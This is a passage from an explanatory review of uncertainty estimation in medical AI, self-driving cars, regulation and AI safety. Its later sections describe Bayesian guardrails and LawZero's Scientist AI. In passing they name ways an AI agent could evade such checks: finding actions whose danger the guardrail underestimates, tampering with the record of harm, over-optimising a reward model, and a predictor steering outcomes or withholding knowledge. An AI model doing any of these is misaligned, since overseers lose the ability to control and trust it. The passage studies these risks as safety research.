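The best-studied medical example is diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022) credits Leibig and colleagues (2017) with introducing the usual test. Researchers rank photographs by the network's uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to an expert, and score the network on the rest. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) made this into a benchmark. It warned that comparing Bayesian methods on small datasets, as researchers usually did, encouraged methods unsuited to large applications.

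In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended the benchmark to distribution shift. They trained 50-layer image networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States to detect disease serious enough to refer to an eye specialist. They tested the networks on 42,670 photographs from the same collection and 2,929 taken in India with different equipment. The table gives each method's error rate, first on all photographs and then on the 30% for which its predictions were most certain.

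| Method | US, all | US, most certain 30% | India, all | India, most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.4% | 3.5% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 9.7% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| Variational inference | 14.3% | 4.1% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| Three variational networks | 12.2% | 3.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% |

Referral helped every method on the US photographs. On the Indian photographs, the ordinary network's most confident predictions were wrong slightly more often than its predictions overall. Variational inference was the least accurate method in the table on the US photographs, but its uncertainty estimates were among the most useful on the Indian ones.

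With the costs above, letting a network answer the 30% of cases it is most certain about is worthwhile only if it gets fewer than 2% of them wrong. On US photographs, only Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of such networks (1.6%) met this limit. On Indian photographs, the lowest error rate of any method was 6.0%. Some of the labels are wrong, so the true error rates may be lower.

Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referral on the Indian photographs was no better than choosing patients at random. They base this on AUROC, which for the ordinary network fell from 0.922 to 0.554 after it referred 70% of patients. The conclusion is too harsh for the deep ensemble, whose error rate fell from 12.5% to 7.6% when it referred half the patients. The two measures probably give different results because the errors left after referral are confident ones, which lower AUROC sharply.

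A conventional evaluation would not have revealed the problem. On the Indian photographs, before any referral, AUROC was higher than on the US ones, and nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum standard of 85% sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test detects) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

A second test trained the networks without severe cases and then measured how well they recognised them. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of these cases, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But variational inference, which had performed well under the change of country, missed some severe cases with high confidence. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that works under one kind of shift will work under another.

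*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) pools 39,970 photographs from three public collections, including the two above. Its Bayesian network runs 30 times on each photograph and sorts them into four grades with 80% accuracy. Tests like this simulate the referral, so they cannot measure how doctors respond to it or what happens to the patients.

### Trials and authorised devices

Breast screening provides better evidence about routing real patients. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this required 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every mammogram, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. In 2026, the trial team reported that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

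That score measures suspicion of cancer, not the chance that the network is wrong. Radiologists also saw the areas that the AI had marked, so we can't attribute the extra cancers found to the routing alone. The trial supports using a network's score to divide up human work, but it provides no evidence that a Bayesian score would do this better. It also provides no evidence that a network can safely handle its confident cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

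Few authorised devices have had comparable tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices in October 2026, covering about 1,195 distinct devices, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Of 1,357 cleared devices, three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective testing on people.

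*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Randomised trials were reported for only six of them. Sample sizes were available for 323 devices, and the median was 300.

Counting the devices that report the uncertainty of their outputs is harder. The FDA's list identifies devices by name, company, review panel and product code, so a count would mean reading each device's public summary. Many summaries omit even the sample size.

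### Uncertainty in a moving vehicle

A self-driving car must handle uncertainty at several stages. Neural networks detect objects and estimate what and where they are, a tracker combines these detections over time, another model predicts where each object will go, and a planner chooses how to steer and brake.

The tracker is often a Kalman filter, a Bayesian method that engineers have used for decades. It works alongside the networks and takes their outputs as measurements. Suppose the filter expects a cyclist 20 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the detector reports 22 metres with a standard deviation of 1. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its variance:

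(20/4 + 22/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 21.6 metres

The filter calculates a new standard deviation of 0.9 metres. But if the detector's real standard deviation is 3 metres, the combined estimate's real standard deviation is about 2.4 metres, nearly three times the calculated value. The earlier example of an instrument less precise than assumed had the same fault.

Repeated measurements can also create false confidence when their errors share a cause. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, it would miss her in ten successive frames only once in ten billion times. But if it misses her because of her dark clothing, it may miss her in all ten.

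The planner can use the referral rule to decide when to brake. If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.01%. It usually can't refer the decision to a person, because a driver might need three seconds to take over, and at 50 km/h the car travels 42 metres in that time. Slowing down is less disruptive than a hard stop and gives the sensors time to collect more evidence.

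A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates why the later of these stages have to use the uncertainty that the earlier ones produce. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an Uber test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. A tracker that kept several possible classes at once could have kept her movements too.

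Some probabilistic methods have worked on physical machines. *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) used Gaussian processes to correct a full-size driverless race car's model of its own motion, which shortened its lap times by about a tenth. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) made a small car and a quadrotor move more slowly when their collision predictions were uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person which of several actions to take.

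These tests took place on closed tracks or in laboratories. For public roads, researchers mostly evaluate uncertainty estimates on recorded datasets. A recording can show whether a detector was less certain when it was wrong, but the recorded traffic doesn't react when the car brakes. Companies that run driverless taxis, such as Waymo, publish crash rates from public roads, but those rates cover the whole vehicle, so they don't show how much its uncertainty estimates contribute.

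### What regulators ask for

The most detailed medical text is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft. It recommends that manufacturers explain any calibration of the model's output and how they chose its thresholds. It also recommends that their public summaries describe the statistical confidence of predictions "as applicable". For devices that give a continuous risk score, the draft lists calibration plots among the suitable evaluation methods.

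The draft also recommends 95% confidence intervals for measures such as sensitivity. These intervals describe the device's average performance, not how reliable each patient's result is.

In the draft, FDA warns that the images some devices discard as low quality may really be the difficult cases. This applies directly to selective prediction. Suppose device A rejects 200 of 1,000 images and gets 760 of the other 800 right (95%), while device B rejects 50 and gets 855 of the other 950 right (90%). If we count every rejected image as an error, as FDA suggests for a worst-case check, A's accuracy falls to 76% and B's to 85.5%. This check is too harsh if a doctor reads the rejected images, but it shows how much of A's lead may come from avoiding hard cases.

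FDA plans to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. The agency also has a web page on uncertainty quantification for AI-enabled devices, but *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) classes that page as regulatory research, not guidance.

The EU AI Act is law, but it is less specific about uncertainty. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the developer measured it. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it. These duties mostly don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' laws.

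For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a framework for the safety of AI components, from setting requirements to monitoring the components in use. Developers have to support their safety claims with an assurance argument, similar to the safety cases described at the start. It covers AI in general and doesn't require a particular kind of model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses uncertainty more directly. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. The guidance calls for an indication of how reliable an output is, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty. It also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for.

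None of these four texts requires a Bayesian method. A manufacturer could meet a request for reliable confidence estimates with an ordinary network, temperature scaling and good test data. A Bayesian network would need the same test data, because its posterior is not evidence that its probabilities match the frequency of errors in use.

### Rare failures

Even a good calibration test provides little evidence about rare, severe failures. Suppose a network confidently misreads a situation that occurs once in 100,000 cases. A test set of 10,000 cases has about a 10% chance of containing an example. If it contains one, that error changes ECE by at most 0.0001, however severe the consequences would have been.

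The number of trials needed to support a low failure rate follows from a short calculation. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
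| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. The first row matches the median sample of 300 for the FDA-cleared devices above, so even a perfect result in a study of that size would only rule out error rates of 1% or more. If 30 of the 300 patients had the disease and the device found them all, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

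The last row corresponds to aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need over 12 years. Strictly, testing would have to restart with each new version of the software, and the results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove.

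Bayesian statistics can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the assessor accepts a prior. If earlier evidence counts as two million failure-free trials, another million is enough to support a failure rate of one in a million. The assessor has to decide whether the earlier evidence, perhaps from simulation or an older version of the system, should count for that much.

A better use of uncertainty estimates is to build a monitor that catches failures. If a network fails once in 10,000 cases and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, an uncaught failure occurs once in 100,000 cases. Testing the combined system for this rate would take 300,000 trials without an uncaught failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 30,000 failure-free trials of the network and about 30 examples of failures, all of which the monitor must catch. The separate tests would support each part's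 rate with 95% confidence, and therefore the combined rate with at least 90% confidence.

Collecting those 30 failures from ordinary cases would take about 300,000 cases, so developers would have to produce most of the failures deliberately, in simulations or under difficult conditions. The result applies only if failures in use resemble the ones the developers produced. A monitor tested on US photographs would have seemed effective for the retinal networks, but on Indian photographs the ordinary network got one in seven of its most confident answers wrong.

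## Bayesian guardrails and the Scientist AI proposal

Some researchers hope that uncertainty estimates can help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Marius Hobbhahn began a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning for this reason and changed his mind after about a year. Hobbhahn (2022), in *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, gave three reasons:

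- Making large networks Bayesian takes a lot of computation, and the resulting uncertainty estimates are not very good.
- The Bayesian version of a new kind of model usually arrives years late.
- Measuring how far a system is misaligned doesn't make it aligned.

The complaint about delay has weakened, since partly Bayesian versions of recent language models followed within a year. Specialists largely agree with the complaint about quality. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, a report on a research seminar, concedes that Bayesian deep learning often has less practical impact than promised. The third reason is the most serious because better algorithms would not remove it. A system could predict the damage from a cyberattack with perfect calibration and still carry out the attack.

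Several researchers replied to the post. Sebastian Farquhar had started his doctorate with the same hopes and shared many of the doubts. But he pointed out that many feared failures of advanced AI involve mistaken generalisation, in which a system applies what it has learned to cases where it doesn't hold. He expected probability theory to remain a useful guide because it describes how to learn from evidence correctly. Mark van der Wilk argued that people mostly test Bayesian methods where they help least, on prediction tasks with plenty of data. He recommended problems in which a system has to gather data and make decisions, such as industrial experiments. Vanessa Kosoy noted that some alignment proposals depend on good uncertainty estimates because they have a system avoid catastrophic errors by acting only when its confidence is above a threshold.

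Hobbhahn was not persuaded, and in a later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, he estimated that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should work on Bayesian ML. He expects deception by AI systems to be among the biggest long-term risks, and thinks studying the inner workings of networks is a better way to address it. He also expects advanced AI to be made up of many networks, in which case guarantees for individual networks would not cover the whole system.

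In reply, Kosoy identifies the most promising use of uncertainty estimates. They might stop a system from taking an action that could be disastrous, even though they can't give it better goals.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that seem too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how a guardrail should decide whether to block an action when several theories fit the data but imply different levels of danger.

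A Bayesian guardrail is like a committee in which each member holds a different theory and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it never underestimates the harm, but a single far-fetched theory can block every action. The committee should therefore give less weight to implausible theories. The guardrail measures a theory's plausibility by its posterior probability.

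Suppose an agent proposes an action and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The products add up to 0.0117, so the posterior predictive chance of harm is about 1.2%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used this average, and block it if it used the highest estimate, 90%. The average is right for someone who fully trusts the prior, but Bengio and colleagues want a figure that holds whichever theory is true.

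In another cautious design, the agent acts only if the action is acceptable under every plausible theory, and otherwise asks a person. In this example the agent would ask, because C predicts disaster. The answer would be new evidence that might rule out C and reduce the need to ask again.

### Deriving the harm bound

The true theory can look implausible for a while if the data happen to be misleading. The first step of the derivation limits how far its posterior probability can fall. Suppose that probability is now p. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule changes it to

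p × P\*(z) / P̄(z)

where P\*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and P̄(z) is the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is therefore (1/p) × P̄(z)/P\*(z). Since the observations really come from the true theory, its expected value after the next one is

Σ P\*(z) × P̄(z) / (p P\*(z)) = (1/p) Σ P̄(z) ≤ 1/p

So the inverse of the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying her money by ten. By the same rule, the inverse has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

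The second step uses the products in the table. Let hᵢ be the chance of harm under theory i, and h\* the chance under the true theory. The true theory's product cannot exceed the largest product, so

P(true | D) × h\* ≤ maxᵢ P(i | D) hᵢ

Dividing by the lowest value that the first step allows for P(true | D) gives the bound:

h\* ≤ maxᵢ P(i | D) hᵢ / (δ × P(true))

P(true) is the prior probability of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory that is, so a user has to assume a minimum for it. If each of the three theories started with a prior of at least 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the largest product, 0.009, gives a bound of 0.009 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.30. With 90% confidence, the true chance of harm is at most 30%.

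If the true theory's prior might be as low as one in a million, the same formula gives a bound of 90,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Such small priors are realistic. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, a 20-bit theory has a prior of about one in a million, and a useful theory of the world would take far more bits.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a stronger bound, which excludes any theory whose posterior is too low for it to be true at the chosen confidence level. With priors of at least 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.03. Theory C's posterior is below that, so the bound is theory B's estimate of 2%, and a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. With a prior of one in a million, the cut-off would be too low to exclude C, and the bound would be 90%.

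The result also depends heavily on the confidence required. If the priors are at least 0.3 but the user wants 99% confidence instead of 90%, the cut-off falls to 0.003. Theory C then counts again, and the bound rises from 2% to 90%.

Both bounds hold even if the data change over time, for example because the agent's own behaviour changes. If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the guardrail can use the simpler rule of picking the theory with the largest product, here C, and using its estimate of harm. After enough data, this estimate is never too low. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so a developer can't tell when the rule becomes safe to use.

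### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten random binary digits. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines which features earn a reward, and each reward includes random noise. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists and updates its beliefs after each reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. The actions with high rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

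Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail at each of several limits. For comparison, one guardrail used the true chance of an explosion instead of an estimate.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk cause an explosion 93% of the time. The limit for a single action has to be much lower than the risk people would accept for a whole task.

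The performance of the guardrail based on the stronger bound depended mostly on its cut-off. With a very low cut-off, it considered nearly every theory and blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With a cut-off close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With cut-offs in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

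Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the bound's guarantee holds with 90% confidence only if the cut-off is below about 0.0001, at the most restrictive end of the range. At the cut-offs where the agent could still earn much, the formal guarantee is probably weak or absent. The test also favoured the method, since the true theory was always among the candidates and the computer could calculate the posterior exactly.

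Real guardrails would have neither advantage, and Bengio and colleagues list several other open problems. Guardrails need a way to limit overcaution, because some theories that call harmless actions harmful will fit the data however much is collected. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Guardrails would also need a neural network to estimate the posterior, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger that network underestimates.

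Another problem is that an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. They make the same predictions until the recording fails, so no earlier data can separate them. A guardrail that keeps both theories could still block the first attempt at tampering, provided the first theory treats tampering as harmful.

### Caution about learned rewards

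The same kind of caution can help when developers train a language model with a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. If they optimise hard enough for high scores, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The model will overrate the highest-scoring answer by 2.5 points on average. Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces this overestimate to 1.1 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 1.9 points.

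Hobbhahn's overview suggests only that a distribution over reward functions might help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had some success with a simple version in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They scored each answer by the lowest rating from any reward model in an ensemble, or by the average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. When a system generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, these methods practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced over-optimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. However, the experiment used another reward model in place of human judgement, so it doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

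As in other uses of ensembles, the benefit is limited when all the members make similar errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single ones but left some over-optimisation for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that adapters trained on one base model disagree much less than independently trained networks.

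### Scientist AI

A guardrail is only as reliable as the predictions it uses, and a network that makes those predictions could itself have unwanted goals. To address this, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without trying to influence them. In his 2023 talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he was already looking for safety guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the system. The nonprofit had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million at the time, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

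LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make the fullest argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). They blame current training methods for implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behaviour that no developer specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Rewarding it for answers that people like then gives it an incentive to influence them. Their design has four main parts: a differently organised dataset, a predictor, a restriction on training and a guardrail.

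**Separating facts from claims.** A program first rewrites the training data as statements that are either true or false. Measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what and when. For example, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". This record is true even though the claim is false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor has to weigh the claim itself against the evidence.

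For example, suppose a chemical is equally likely to be toxic or safe, and a careful author would call it toxic 80% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the author calls it toxic, the predictor should put the probability that it is toxic at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%. If the author works for a rival company and would call it toxic 80% of the time in either case, the probability should stay at 50%. An ordinary language model learns how likely people are to write that the chemical is toxic, rather than how likely it is to be toxic.

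**Approximating the posterior.** A neural network, the predictor, then learns to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, given the whole dataset and any conditions in the question. It can answer directly or use a second network, the explainer, which proposes other relevant statements. The predictor estimates how probable those are and averages over them. When the data record a claim, the explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that the claim is true, even in fields such as politics, where the dataset contains few direct facts.

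**Training without regard to consequences.** The proposal bars developers from rewarding or selecting a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if the predictor announces 50%, but a 90% chance if it announces 90%, because frightened customers withdraw their money. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Training on real outcomes would therefore reward the predictor for frightening the customers.

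Scientist AI avoids this by training on a fixed dataset, so the predictor can't improve its score during a training run by changing the world. It can still learn to estimate the effects of its own announcements, and those effects can enter a later dataset as ordinary records. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, separate code chooses between them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

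Before the system releases an answer, its guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the release. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%, because that increase raises the log-odds by 1.6. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using the predictor in the same way to check the actions of other companies' AI agents.

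### Why training should rarely produce a dangerous predictor

A perfectly trained predictor would equal the posterior, which has no goals. Real training is imperfect, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that the predictors it produces are also unlikely to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit.

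They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is then at most C × R, so the average over bands is too:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

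If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The algebra is simple, but the guarantee depends on whether C and R are actually small.

The case for a small C is that nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm, so any increase would be accidental. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. One example is a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical messages each, which would require the predictor to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

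Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument that R is small relies on a similar intuition, and errors in neural networks often share a cause. A predictor that doesn't classify emotional dependence as harmful could approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors had this fault, 1% would be dangerous. The guardrail also responds only to differences between harm estimates, so a predictor that gave every message the same estimate would approve them all. The design requires a minimum share of safety questions in training, which should remove a fault that crude but may not remove subtler ones.

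R would also be hard to measure. A network with random weights almost never has a low loss, so sampling random networks provides little information about the low-loss bands, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

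### What the argument assumes

The proof also depends on conditions that a real system might not meet:

- At least one of the causal models that the system considers must be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by allowing any model that someone could write as text or code, which makes misspecification less likely but the posterior much harder to compute.
- The data must be informative, and nobody may have selected them to steer the predictor towards harm.
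- The network must understand factual statements as people intend them, including in fields where its data consist almost entirely of claims.
- The guardrail must be safe when it uses the exact posterior.

Checking each answer separately does not guarantee the last condition. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far below a threshold of 1. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which raises the chance of disaster from one in a million to about 2%. Developers would need to limit total risk as well as the risk from each answer, and the paper leaves the design of a total limit to future work.

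The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That is reasonable when someone asks about toxins but not when a car has to brake or steer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes due to limited data or computation, attacks with misleading inputs, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't show that the posterior is right about the world. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a predictor without hidden goals will approve the dangerous action. The earlier results for accurate posteriors on distorted photographs show that this worry also applies in practice.

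Developers must also specify the harm. They can do so in ordinary language, and the predictor can account for several interpretations. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection is that a network may hold information that its answers don't reveal. Alignment researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI partly addresses the problem by making the explainer state its reasons in ordinary language, with each reason's probability affecting the answer. A made-up reason should therefore increase the training loss. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper argues only that training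 is unlikely to produce a network that gives coherent explanations while steering its answers on safety questions, and accepts that such a network could exist in principle.

Another objection is that the theorem doesn't yet apply to agents, the systems that cause the most concern. Companies want AI systems that carry out tasks, and a predictor can do so only as part of a larger program. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. But LawZero said in its July announcement that the published argument doesn't by itself cover agents built on the predictor, and described them as current research.

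The interview's introduction also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late, since leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. The design makes the second problem worse because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, whose pretraining may already have taught it to imitate human goals. LawZero would therefore have to repeat the most expensive stage of training on rewritten data. A guardrail might not need to match the agent it supervises in every skill, but it would have to interpret the agent's plans well enough to predict their effects.

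LawZero also says that accuracy and safety do not trade off. This holds for the predictor, since a more accurate estimate of harm makes the guardrail better, but it is doubtful for the whole system. In the bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails prevented explosions by blocking nearly every action, and a company under commercial pressure might loosen or remove such a guardrail.

### No trained prototype so far

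The July 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. It states what the program that separates facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't provide the program. None of the three works on LawZero's research page reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The only experimental one tests whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. That experiment concerns models' awareness of being in training, not Bayesian prediction.

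Development was continuing in July 2026, when NVIDIA donated computing resources. LawZero (2026) said that such resources would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

Bengio and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning an existing language model on the rewritten data with the new objective, which takes less compute than training a predictor from scratch. The fine-tuned model would lack the theoretical protection of one trained from scratch, but researchers could compare it with the original model. They could ask both models whether a claim is true and who has made it, rephrase and translate the questions, and check whether the claim's popularity affects the answers about truth. A fair test of the guardrail would give both models the same agent actions and compare how many harmful ones each blocks when both block the same share of harmless ones. The original model should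 have temperature scaling, as in the earlier comparisons.
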